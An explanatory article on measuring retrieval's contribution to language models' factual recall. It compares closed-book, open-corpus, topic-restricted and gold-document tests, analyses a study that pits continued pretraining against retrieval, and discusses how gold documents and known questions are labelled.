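# Retrieval as a ceiling for factual recall: testing language models with a full corpus, a restricted topic and the right document

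## What the four tests measure and what "upper bound" means

A language model can answer a factual question from its weights, the numerical parameters set during training, which store much of the training text's content in some form. It can also answer from documents supplied in the input with the question. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step to this second method. A retriever ranks the documents in a collection by how well they match the question, the system copies the top few into the model's input, and the model, called the reader, writes an answer from them.

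*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation" for a system that joined a pretrained retriever to a pretrained text generator and trained the two together. Most people now use the name for a simpler method, as *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes, which adds retrieved text to an existing model's prompt without further training.

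A RAG system can get a question wrong because the retriever missed the document or because the reader misread it, and the answer alone does not show which. Missed documents call for better search, while misreading calls for a better model or prompt. The usual way to distinguish the two is to ask the same questions several times and change only the documents the reader gets.

### One question, from filing to answer

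FinanceBench is a collection of questions about the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One of them asks for the net accounts receivable ("net AR") of the packaging company Amcor at the end of its 2020 financial year. The answer, $1,616 million, is on a single page of Amcor's annual report, in the balance-sheet line "Trade receivables, net", which lists 1,615.9 for 2020 and 1,864.3 for 2019.

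*Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (Kobeissi and Langlais, 2026) tests a fairly standard pipeline on 150 such questions. Before any question arrives, the system cuts every filing into chunks of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Neighbouring chunks overlap by 128 tokens, so that a boundary seldom cuts a useful passage in half. The system then builds an index, which stores a representation of each chunk for quick comparison. When the Amcor question comes in, the retriever scores the chunks against it, and the top k, here five, go into the prompt. The reader, a model with 7 billion parameters, writes the answer. Some pipelines add a reranking step, in which a slower, more accurate model reorders a short list before the top k are chosen.

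A system can score zero on the Amcor question in two ways. The five chunks it retrieves may all come from other companies' balance sheets or from Amcor's report for another year. Or it may retrieve the right chunk, but the reader model wrongly copies the figure from the 2019 column.

BM25, the standard lexical method, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question. Each shared word adds points, and words that are rare in the collection add more, so "Amcor" counts for more than "year". Repetitions of a word also add points, but each adds less than the last. A correction for length keeps long chunks from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

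Dense ranking is meant to compare meanings. A neural network called the embedding model converts every chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in advance, and then converts the question in the same way. The retriever ranks chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's, usually using the dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. This can help with the Amcor question, which uses "net AR" where the balance sheet has "Trade receivables, net". BM25 can match only the word "net" in that line, but a good embedding model can place the two phrases close together.

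An open-corpus score applies only to the retriever tested, and whether dense retrieval or BM25 works better depends on the collection. In Kobeissi and Langlais's tests, dense ranking put the right filing in the top five for 88% of questions, compared with 32% for BM25. The methods performed almost equally on *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), a benchmark built from intelligence reports, where BM25 had a chunk recall of 0.877 in the top ten and two dense models had 0.885 and 0.892. Lewis and colleagues found that replacing their dense retriever with BM25 cut accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 44.0% to 31.8%, but slightly raised it on a fact-checking task, perhaps because the claims to check were full of names.

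### Recall@k

Recall@k measures a retriever's performance without involving the reader. Annotators label a gold document for each question, which is a document that contains the evidence needed to answer it. Recall@k is the share of questions whose gold document is among the top k results. If the gold documents for five questions rank 1, 2, 4, 9 and 60, recall@1 is 20%, recall@5 is 60% and recall@10 is 80%. Recall reaches 100% only when k is at least 60.

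The number depends on the unit being retrieved and on what counts as a hit, which papers don't always state clearly at the start. The dense retriever that found the right filing 88% of the time recovered on average only 34% of the gold pages, so a system can score well at finding documents and still give the reader the wrong part of them. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), which describes an early system for answering questions from the whole of Wikipedia, counted a question as a success if the text of its answer appeared in any of the top five pages. This method needs no gold labels, but a page can contain the string "1,616" for reasons unrelated to Amcor.

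For questions that need several documents, testers must also choose whether to count a hit when any of them is retrieved or only when all of them are. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) used questions that each require two to four facts from a pool of 609 news articles. With ten chunks retrieved, the results contained at least one of the gold facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

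### The four tests

Each test puts the same questions to the same reader, with the same prompt and the same scoring rule.

| Test | What the retriever searches | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Nothing | The question alone |
| Open-corpus | The whole collection | The question and the top k results |
| Topic-restricted | Only documents chosen for their topic, entity or source | The question and the top k results |
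| Gold-document | Nothing | The question and the gold document |

Many papers call the last of these the oracle setting, but some also use "oracle" when a retriever still has to search inside the gold document.

The difference between the closed-book and open-corpus scores measures the net benefit of retrieval to this model. The benefit is net because retrieval also causes some errors. A model may answer a question correctly from its weights but get it wrong when a misleading chunk is added to the input.

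Restricting the search from the whole collection to a smaller pool removes off-topic documents. For the Amcor question, a pool of Amcor's own filings excludes other companies' balance sheets. It still includes Amcor's reports for neighbouring years, which are more harmful distractors (documents without the needed evidence) because they look almost identical to the right report. Any rise in accuracy therefore measures the accuracy lost to off-topic documents, which may be a small part of the total lost to retrieval.

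When the model is given the gold document instead of the restricted pool, the retriever can no longer miss it, and the reader no longer has to pick the right passage out of several. The two accuracy figures can't separate these effects without a record of whether the gold document was among the results for each question.

Reading loss, the accuracy still missing when the reader has the gold document, can be large. On GeopoliticalQA, the best reader gave flawed answers to 28% of plain factual questions and 70% of questions about risk, even with the right context. Small models make cruder errors. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 wrong answers that models of up to 7 billion parameters gave despite having the gold passage. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of these answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage. Wrong reference answers and mislabelled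 gold documents also count towards reading loss, although they aren't the reader's errors.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) reports three of the four tests, all but the topic-restricted one, for nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladesh's customs rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 35.4% closed-book, 57.1% with retrieval over the whole corpus and 68.5% with the gold documents. Retrieval therefore added 21.7 points. The retrieval gap (gold-document accuracy minus open-corpus accuracy) was 11.4 points, and the reading loss (100% minus gold-document accuracy) was 31.5. A team that improved only the search would be working on the smaller problem. Some of the reading loss is specific to this benchmark, however, because one of its tasks puts a false statement in the prompt that contradicts the documents.

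The difference between two of these scores measures the effect of narrowing the pool only if nothing else changes between the runs. Kobeissi and Langlais compare three nested pools: all filings, the gold filing, and the gold pages. On 50 questions with numerical answers, the reader got 6 right with the strongest off-the-shelf retriever and the full pool, 13 with the gold filing, and 17 with the gold pages. But the full-pool run used query rewriting and reranking, while the restricted runs used the plain dense retriever. The increase from 6 to 13 therefore reflects both a smaller pool and a weaker retriever, and probably understates the benefit of the smaller pool.

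### Three claims under one phrase

Some papers describe a score as an upper bound or a ceiling, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The gold-document score is an upper bound on the accuracy a given reader could reach with better search only if other documents add nothing. No retriever can do better than find the right document every time, but the reader may answer some questions correctly only with other documents. The retrieval gap equals the share of questions the reader gets right only with the gold document, minus the share it gets right only with the retrieved ones. If the second share is larger, the gap is negative and the gold-document score is not an upper bound.

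Models do sometimes score higher with retrieved text than with the gold documents. Sobhani and colleagues tested nine models on customs tasks, including one where the model must decide whether a statement about a rule is accurate. All nine did better on that task with retrieval than with gold, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. On another task, which asks for a single value such as a duty rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94.1% with retrieval and 88.0% with gold. This is probably because the gold setting included more irrelevant text. It supplied whole documents, some of them very long, while the retriever supplied at most ten selected clauses. Gold labels can also be incomplete, so a retriever may find a helpful document that the annotators never marked.

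A restricted pool gives a still weaker bound, because the score depends on the retriever as well as the reader. Kobeissi and Langlais describe their gold-filing and gold-page results as "empirical upper bounds", but they also report that a setup searching every filing with a page ranker trained on financial filings got 15 numerical questions right, against 13 for the gold-filing setup. A difference of two questions is weak evidence, but the ranker's page recall on numerical questions was also higher, at 0.81 against 0.68. A good retriever searching a large pool can beat a mediocre one searching a small pool. Neither setup beat the gold-page score of 17.

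If the retriever returns only part of the evidence a question requires, even a highly capable reader cannot give an answer that rests wholly on retrieved evidence. Banerjee and colleagues state that for this limit to apply, the annotations must be exhaustive and every annotated fact must be necessary. Under those conditions, at most 19% of the questions can receive fully grounded answers, because the retriever found all the required facts for only that share.

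It doesn't limit how many answers can be correct. In a pilot with 50 of these questions, GPT-5 got 60% right from the same ten-chunk retrieval. The 19% probably comes from a larger set of questions, since 19% of 50 is not a whole number, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. Some of the extra correct answers may have come from the model's weights, and some from lucky guesses or from questions that could be answered with half the evidence. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 86% when it received every gold article along with 20 distractor articles, so the missing evidence did matter. Lewis and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in 2020. On Natural Questions, their system was right 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Memory may not account for all of those correct answers either, since a document can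 contain clues to an answer without stating it.

Checking whether answers rest on documents therefore requires a separate test. Banerjee and colleagues make the model cite the lines it relied on, and give full credit only when the answer and the citation are both right. Running the closed-book test on the same questions takes less effort but is a rougher check.

The remaining use of the phrase comes from research on weight updates, which store new facts in the model's parameters so that it can answer without documents. There are three main kinds. Continued pretraining continues the original next-word training on new documents, such as this year's news. Fine-tuning on question-answer pairs trains the model on facts in the form in which people will later ask for them. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026), for example, does this with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the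 original ones unchanged. Direct editing looks for the parameters that carry a particular outdated fact and changes them. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) treats continual fine-tuning, editing and RAG as rival ways to keep a model's knowledge current.

After updating a model, researchers give it a closed-book test, and the obvious score to compare the result with is that of RAG on the same questions. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) reports that continued pretraining fell about 30% short of an "oracle retrieval-augmented upper bound". In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), continued pretraining on synthetic text gave more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval did.

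These are useful benchmarks, but they are not upper bounds in the mathematical sense. The trained model and the RAG system draw on different stores of information, so a closed-book score after training can exceed a retrieval score. The benchmark also varies with the retrieval test used. A trained model that scores well below the gold-document test may still beat an open-corpus search that often misses the right document. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) uses RAG as an upper bound on factual recall, with retrieval pools of three sizes. By one of its measures, a trained model scored above retrieval from the largest pool and below retrieval from the other two.

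## A worked case: pools of 10,000 documents, 100 documents and one

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, of the University of Trento, published a study in January 2026 that is mainly about continued pretraining. Developers usually track such training by its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, and take a falling loss as a sign that the model is learning the facts in the documents. To check this, the researchers asked the models factual questions without documents after every epoch (one pass through the training text). For comparison, the models also answered the same questions with retrieval from one of three pools. "All" contains 9,171 Wikipedia pages, "Main" contains 100, and "Gold" contains only the page the question came from.

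### Pages, questions and scores

The researchers started from the Wikipedia portion of Dolma, the public text collection used to train the OLMo language models. They used a name-recognition program to count how many of the 6.14 million Wikipedia documents mention each person and place. They then drew 25 people and 25 places with high counts, and 25 of each with low counts, for 100 entities in total. Finally, they collected pages that mention these entities and replaced each page with its Wikipedia version from 2 January 2025.

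Every entity had to appear in at least 1,000 documents, so even the low-frequency group includes Rafael Nadal, Michelle Obama and Ed Sheeran. The study therefore can't show how training and retrieval compare on very obscure subjects. The document counts also describe OLMo's training data better than that of Meta's LLaMA models, which were trained on a different collection.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote twenty candidate questions about each entity from its main Wikipedia page, and the researchers kept ten after reviewing them. Some questions are about a fixed fact, and others are about something that changes, such as the post a person holds now. The rest concern events in a stated period, links between two entities, or the same fact in different words. Answers have at most five words, and the prompt excluded dates, numbers and lists. Since every question came from a main page, the Main pool always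 contains the gold document.

The readers were OLMo 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and LLaMA 3.2 1B, all tuned to follow instructions. The number before the B is the parameter count in billions. These are small models from 2024, and a current frontier model would probably lose far fewer points in reading.

The score is ROUGE-1 recall, the number of words an answer shares with the reference answer divided by the number of words in the reference:

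ROUGE-1 recall = shared words / words in the reference

If the reference is "Emmanuel Macron", the answers "Macron" and "Brigitte Macron" both score 0.5. "The president is Emmanuel Macron" scores 1, because recall doesn't penalize extra words. *Abstractive Summarization of Large Document Collections Using GPT* (2023) points out that ROUGE measures overlap rather than meaning. For example, "America" scores zero against "United States". An average of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right.

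Some of the same researchers had found a related measure badly misleading. In *Should We Fine-Tune or RAG?*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA 2 the gold document for questions about books and films. Its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words shared with the reference, was 23.2 with prompting alone and 73.4 after fine-tuning. Yet human judges found 80% of the prompted model's answers valid, against 75% for the fine-tuned one. The prompted model had written longer answers, which lowered its ROUGE-L score. Recall doesn't penalize length, though it can be too high for a long answer that happens to include the right words.

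### What a smaller pool adds

The table gives average recall, with high- and low-frequency entities weighted equally. The "after training" column shows the best score from any of the study's five training methods at an even-numbered epoch, the only epochs listed in the paper's appendix. According to the paper, ordinary training of LLaMA 1B peaked at epoch 7, so that model's true best may be slightly higher.

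| Reader | Closed-book, before training | Closed-book, after training | All (9,171 pages) | Main (100 pages) | Gold (1 page) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41 | 49 | 51.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| LLaMA 8B | 52 | 54 | 59 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| LLaMA 1B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 56.5 | 60 |

The retrieval gap, from All to Gold, is 11 points for OLMo, 9.5 for LLaMA 8B and 10 for LLaMA 1B. Main closes most of this gap even though the retriever still has 100 pages to choose from. The gain is 8 points for OLMo (73% of the gap), 6.5 for LLaMA 8B (68%) and 6.5 for LLaMA 1B (65%). The smaller pool also has a different kind of distractor, so the gain isn't purely an effect of size.

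A working system might not get all of this gain. The researchers took their questions from the 100 main pages, so they knew that every answer was on one of them. Users' questions come with no such guarantee. But a search engine could identify the person or place in a question and favour the page with that title, which would probably provide much of the benefit.

The gap is nearly the same for all three readers, although LLaMA 8B has about eight times as many parameters as LLaMA 1B. The larger model's extra capacity did little to make up for poor search results. The differences between the models shrink when they are given the gold page. LLaMA 8B leads LLaMA 1B by 22 points closed-book but by only 8.5 with the gold page. Much of the larger model's advantage on these questions came from remembering facts that a document can supply.

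### Are most of the remaining errors retrieval errors?

These scores suggest that retrieval noise (unhelpful text among the results) does not cause most of the remaining errors, although Mousavi and colleagues, who reported the scores, infer that it does. The next table breaks down the gap between the All score and 100.

| Reader | Recovered by Main | Further recovered by Gold | Still missing with Gold | Retrieval gap as a share of the total |
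|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 8 | 3 | 37.5 | 23% |
| LLaMA 8B | 6.5 | 3 | 31.5 | 23% |
| LLaMA 1B | 6.5 | 3.5 | 40 | 20% |

With the All pool, OLMo falls 48.5 points short of a perfect score. Supplying the gold page reduces the shortfall by 11 points, to 37.5. For all three models, 77% to 80% of the shortfall remains when page-level retrieval is perfect.

The inference would hold if the Gold score were the highest any system could reach on these questions, because any shortfall from it would then be a retrieval loss by definition. Some of the points missing from the Gold score may be out of reach, since a system can lose points when the reference answer is wrong or when it words a correct answer differently. When Alghisi and colleagues had people judge the reference answers in their own test, only 90% passed as valid. But 31.5 to 40 points is a lot to attribute to scoring, and the study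 has no human check to show how many of those points scoring explains.

Retrieval can be the main source of error. In that 2024 test, human judges accepted 25% to 45% of answers based on retrieved documents and 70% to 80% of answers based on the gold document, depending on the model and whether it had been fine-tuned. By the same arithmetic, the retrieval gap made up between half and nearly three quarters of the shortfall. These numbers are rough, since every percentage is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 answers per setting. The documents were also much easier to handle, because they were plot summaries averaging 600 tokens, short enough for a reader to take in whole.

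Wikipedia pages are often far longer than the 2,048 tokens OLMo accepts, so it is unclear what "Gold" measures. The page on the United States, one of the 100 entities, is one example. The researchers must have shortened such pages for OLMo or selected passages from them. If they cut pages at a fixed length, some answers were missing from OLMo's input, and no model could have found them there. If a retriever picked the passages, OLMo's 37.5 points include failures to find the right passage on the right page, which are also retrieval errors and would bring the paper's inference closer to the truth. The LLaMA models accept much longer inputs and could have received whole pages, but then they would have had to find one sentence among thousands of words.

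The paper cites the 2024 study for its retrieval method but does not state whether it reused that study's settings. In the 2024 study, the retriever ranked whole documents with the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 and passed the top three to the reader in full. Alghisi and colleagues did not split documents because splitting them would have made the retriever harder to score. Three full Wikipedia pages would not fit into OLMo's input, so the settings must have changed for at least that model.

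A sharper test could use existing material, since the prompt that produced the questions also told GPT-4o to copy out the passage containing each answer. Giving the readers only that passage would remove the search within the page. If LLaMA 8B's score then rose from 68.5 to 90, most of the apparent reading loss would be a failure to locate the passage. If the score stayed near 70, the cause would be the reader, the references or the scoring rule.

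### Retrieval against training

The researchers report that retrieval consistently outperforms training. This holds for average recall, even with the largest pool (All), but the size of the lead depends heavily on the pool. OLMo's best listed checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in training) is 2.5 points behind All and 13.5 behind Gold, the pool containing only the right document. LLaMA 8B is 5 points behind All and 14.5 behind Gold, and LLaMA 1B is 10 behind All and 20 behind Gold.

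The share of retrieval's benefit that training recovers also depends on the pool. Training raised OLMo's recall by 8 points, while retrieval from All raised it by 10.5 and the gold page by 21.5. Training therefore recovered 76% of the benefit of retrieval from All, but only 37% of the benefit of the gold page. The corresponding figures are 29% and 12% for LLaMA 8B, and 50% and 33% for LLaMA 1B.

The general result has exceptions. On high-frequency entities, retrieval from All sometimes only tied with the best checkpoint. And when the researchers counted how many of the 100 entities a model had learned, instead of averaging over questions, OLMo covered 25 with the All pool and 33 after training. The two measures can disagree because the count depends on how correct answers are distributed across entities. A model's weights may hold a lot about one person and almost nothing about another, while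 a retriever's misses are probably spread more evenly. If the averages are similar, the uneven pattern produces more entities with nearly every answer right.

Training barely changed the gap in scores between rarer and more common entities. Before training, each model scored 16 points lower on the low-frequency group than on the high-frequency one. At the best checkpoints in the table, the difference was still between 14 and 17 points. This fits the finding in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* that models acquired new knowledge more easily when it related to what they already knew.

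### Recall during training

All the training used LoRA, and the researchers ran it in five ways. One was plain training on the pages. Two penalized the model for drifting from an earlier state, either the original model (the paper's "pre-trained regularization") or a more recent state ("step-wise regularization"). Another inserted tags around the names in the text, and the last presented the material in a planned order, a technique called curriculum learning.

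OLMo's plain run shows the pattern the paper emphasises. Perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 is roughly like choosing among eight equally likely tokens. General skill is the average of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (academic and professional subjects) and SocialIQA (everyday social situations).

| Epoch | Perplexity | Factual recall | Entities known | General skill |
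|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 41 | 17 | 64 |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45 | 27 | 54 |
| 4 | 8.05 | 41 | 25 | 56 |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39 | 21 | 56 |
| 8 | 7.76 | 38 | 17 | 55 |
| 10 | 7.65 | 35 | 13 | 56 |

Perplexity improves at every step, while recall peaks early and then falls below its starting point. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would get a model that scored 35 on recall, when an earlier one had scored 45. Perplexity is no more reliable for comparing methods. Adding tags cut OLMo's perplexity at epoch 2 to 4.74, presumably because the tags are easy to predict, but recall was 42, lower than without tags.

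The other two models follow this curve less closely. LLaMA 1B's recall rose from 30 to 40 by epoch 4 and was still at 40 in epoch 10. LLaMA 8B's recall began at 52, dipped to 48 and ended at 51, even though its perplexity fell from 7.16 to 5.56 between epochs 2 and 10. Falling perplexity did not predict how recall changed in any of the three models.

LLaMA 1B lost its gain in a much longer run. The researchers trained it for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages behind the questions. Recall peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to about 20–23%, below the 30% it had scored before training. General skill dropped from 50% to under 30% within ten epochs and never recovered.

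Mousavi and colleagues conclude that too little exposure can't be the explanation. The run makes it very unlikely that more passes over the same text would have helped. It is weaker evidence about training in general, because 100 passes over 100 fixed pages is extreme repetition and can lead the model to memorise wording. The peak was slightly lower than the 40 that the same model reached with all 9,171 pages, so the extra pages may have helped, perhaps by stating some of the facts in other words.

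The paper attributes the collapse to forgetting, meaning that later updates overwrite facts the model briefly held, but part of the collapse may be a reduced ability to answer questions. SocialIQA offers three options, so guessing should score about 33%. After ten epochs of plain training LLaMA 1B scored 27%, and one checkpoint from the tagged-text run scored 21%. The scoring program looked for the first A, B or C in the model's output, and scores this far below chance suggest that the model often failed to reply with a usable letter. All three models had been tuned to answer instructions, and the researchers then trained them on plain text without the chat format. If that damaged the habit of answering questions, factual recall would fall even for facts still stored in the weights. Giving the collapsed model the gold pages would test this. A score well below the original 60 would mean that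 the model had lost some of its ability to answer, whether or not it had also forgotten facts.

A penalty for moving away from the model's original state prevented most of the damage, but also most of the learning. Under this penalty, LLaMA 8B's general skill stayed between 68 and 71, compared with 72 before training, and its recall never rose above 53 at the listed epochs. LLaMA 1B gained at most 2 points. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* offers a theoretical reason to expect a similar result. In its analysis of a simplified one-layer model, such penalties change only how fast training converges.

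The researchers also examined LLaMA 1B's internal connections for an explanation. They traced its "knowledge circuit", the 50,000 connections that contribute most to a factual answer, by having it complete sentences about countries' heads of state and swapping in another country's name. After one epoch, most of the connections in the original circuit had dropped out of the top 50,000, and the overlap kept shrinking. They conclude that training keeps changing which connections the model uses to recall facts instead of strengthening a stable set.

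This evidence is weaker than the recall scores. It comes from one sentence template and 16 countries. Three of the expected answers (Donald Trump for the United States, Karol Nawrocki for Poland and Catherine Connolly for Ireland) took office after 2 January 2025, the stated date of the training pages. If that date is right, the model could not have learned from those pages that they were in office. The original circuit also performed best in the last epochs of training, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training had overwritten it.

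### Choices that helped or hindered training

The study selects each model's best checkpoint by its score on the test questions. Five methods and ten epochs give 50 checkpoints, and the highest score among them will be partly due to luck. An average over 1,000 questions has a standard error of around 1.5 points, so LLaMA 8B's best gain, from 52 to 54, may be due to chance. A fair comparison would choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. Retrieval was not selected from 50 versions, so the selection favours training, and retrieval's lead in average recall is probably a little larger than it looks.

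Selecting on recall alone also hides losses in general skill. The LLaMA 8B checkpoint that scored 54 on recall had gained only 2 points, while its general skill fell from 72 to 50. OLMo's best checkpoint lost much less general skill, falling from 64 to 60.

Other choices also limited what training achieved. Training presented the facts only as running text, never as questions and answers. *Autolearn* (2026) found that raw text mostly reinforces facts a model has partly learned, while question-and-answer training does more to add new facts but somewhat weakens recall of old ones. The Trento researchers also chose their learning rates, which set the size of each update, because those rates gave lower perplexity, which their own study found to be a poor guide to recall. Stronger training methods exist, and these results don't establish a limit on their performance.

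The researchers applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, two of the several sets of weights in each layer, which restricts what the model can store. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA harms existing abilities less than updating all the weights does. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, models trained with LoRA scored 0.617 on tests of their earlier skills, and those with every weight updated scored 0.545. Updating every weight might therefore have raised the Trento models' recall, but it could well have increased their losses in general skill.

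The scoring rule may also favour retrieval slightly. GPT-4o took the reference answers from the Wikipedia pages, so a model given the page can copy the same words. A trained model that answers from memory is more likely to use different words, and scoring by word overlap gives no credit for a correct synonym.

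## Choosing questions and labelling the gold documents

The models in the Trento study could already answer many of the questions without documents, so their retrieval scores reflect both memory and reading. To separate the two, a tester needs questions the model can't answer from its weights, and documents that contain the evidence for the answers.

### Finding facts the model has not learned

Facts of this sort concern events after the model's training data ends, have changed since then, come from private records, or are invented. All four kinds have drawbacks. A recent page mostly repeats old facts, so a tester who writes questions from it must pick out the new ones. Changed facts are useful because the model's old answer is now wrong, so its response shows whether it used the document, but both the question and the reference answer need a date. Other researchers usually can't check results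 that rely on private records.

Inventing the documents gives the most control. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, had language models generate roughly 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and other records for a fictional company, Redwood Inference. No model trained before the release can have learned these facts, though later models may, since the collection is public. Invented text can also be repetitive. When the researchers had a model write 100 documents from only a company overview, a second model judged that over 40% very closely resembled another in the set. They reduced the repetition by assigning narrow topics.

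Invented facts may also be a poor guide to how models learn real ones. For this reason, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) decided against using them in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

New facts can also make the search harder. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) points out that benchmarks for complete evidence mostly use facts that are common in training data, while retrievers are increasingly built on the same language models. On the Redwood documents, BM25 found 68.4% of the gold documents in its top ten and a dense retriever found 46.0%, the reverse of their ranking on FinanceBench. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models have seen little text containing a company's codenames and internal acronyms.

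Whatever the source, the closed-book test shows whether the model can already answer. Questions with few possible answers weaken this check, because a model can guess. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for guessing on multiple-choice tests. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know, one guess succeeds for every k − 1 that fail, so:

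share right by luck = (1 − accuracy) / (k − 1)

If a model scores 70% on four-option questions and guesses evenly among the options when it doesn't know the answer, it knows 60% of the answers and guesses another 10% correctly. Real guesses are rarely so even, and it's simpler to ask for a name or a place without offering options.

### Known and unknown questions

Most question sets include some facts the model already knows, so testers should report results separately for known and unknown questions. Documents can only raise accuracy on questions the model always gets wrong without them and only lower it on questions it always gets right, so an average over both can hide a large gain and a large loss.

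Running the closed-book test once and labelling every correctly answered question "known" is a quick way to split the questions, but it exaggerates later losses. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. On the first run it gets about 50 right, and the tester labels those "known". On a second run, with nothing changed, it gets only about 25 of those 50 right, so it seems to have lost half of what it knew. It also gets about 25 of the "unknown" questions right and seems to have learned them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: a group selected for high scores on a noisy test will score lower, on average, the next time.

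Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token, makes the answer to a fixed prompt repeatable, but it doesn't remove the problem. Adding a document changes the prompt, and any change in wording will change some answers.

Gekhman and colleagues measured how many questions fall between known and unknown. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question using ten prompts, each containing four randomly chosen worked examples. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled answers, for a total of 170 answers per question.

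| Category | Result | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, random answers sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

A single greedy run would label the top row and part of the second "known". If the model gets each "maybe known" question right half the time, the known group makes up 35.5% of all questions, and about a sixth of the group would drop out in a rerun with different examples.

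Repeated runs reduce the error but do not remove it. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used the same categories and classified Qwen2-7B twice before fine-tuning. Of the 35,177 questions that were highly known the first time, 3,190 (9%) dropped to "maybe known" on the retest. After fine-tuning, 21% of highly known questions dropped at least one category, so chance could explain nearly half of that apparent loss. However, 3,192 questions fell below "maybe known" after fine-tuning and none did on the retest, so those larger drops are very probably effects of training.

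The remedy is to label questions with one set of runs and measure the baseline with another, as when choosing checkpoints fairly. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) splits repeated answers this way when it compares a model's checkpoints. For a retrieval test, a tester could word each question in ten ways, using five wordings to label it and the other five for the closed-book baseline. If the model scores 88% on the known group with the second five wordings, any harm from documents is measured from 88% rather than 100%. This method can understate true losses, so a loss that still appears is good evidence of harm.

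An "unknown" label means that the model fails to produce the answer, not that its training data lacked it. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) searched the public training text of the language model Pythia. An earlier method had treated a question as beyond a model's knowledge unless the model answered it correctly every time. The training text contained the evidence for 94.7% of the questions that this method ruled out.

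To measure the benefit of retrieval, it is enough to know that the model fails to answer. Whether the model lacks a fact or only fails to produce it matters more in a study of weight updates, because training may only make a stored fact easier to produce. Repeated prompts help here too. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) treats a fact as new only if the model never gets it right with any of several prompts, though even this can't prove that the training data lacked it.

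### What counts as a gold document

Researchers label gold documents in three main ways. They look for the answer string in a passage, use the page someone wrote the question from, or have a person or model check that a passage supports the answer.

String matching takes almost no compute, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, tested it on 115 hand-labelled question-text pairs. They call a text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

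String matching agreed with the hand labels 80.9% of the time. Its error rates imply that 7 of the 54 texts containing the answer string were insufficient, and that 15 of the 62 sufficient texts lacked it. A sufficient text can lack the string because it words the answer differently or because the reference answer is wrong. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed with the hand labels 93% of the time without seeing the reference answers. The set was small and deliberately hard, so these rates won't apply exactly to other collections.

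The source page is a safer choice, since the question's author presumably found the answer there. But the page may be far longer than the reader's input, as some were in the Trento study, and the label doesn't show which part is relevant.

Checked passages are the best basis for a gold-document test. The definition above accepts a text that supports a plausible but wrong answer, so the check should confirm both that the passage supports the reference answer and that the reference answer is right. For example, TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, gives Cleveland as the reference answer for the largest city in Ohio, although Columbus has had more people for decades.

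### How gold labels go wrong

**Unlabelled evidence.** Annotators can't read a whole collection, so they miss documents that would also answer the question. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose. A retriever found a text explaining that the meters rely on an enzyme specific to glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the benchmark labelled the retrieved copy irrelevant.

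The researchers ran four retrievers on 858 questions from conversations and had a language model judge whether each list of five results contained the answer. Among lists without a gold document, the model found the answer in 28% of the weakest retriever's and 72% of the strongest's. Better retrievers find more of the good documents that annotators missed, so most of the strongest retriever's apparent failures were successful searches. On MTRAG, a benchmark with human labels, the share rose from 23% to between 38% and 40%.

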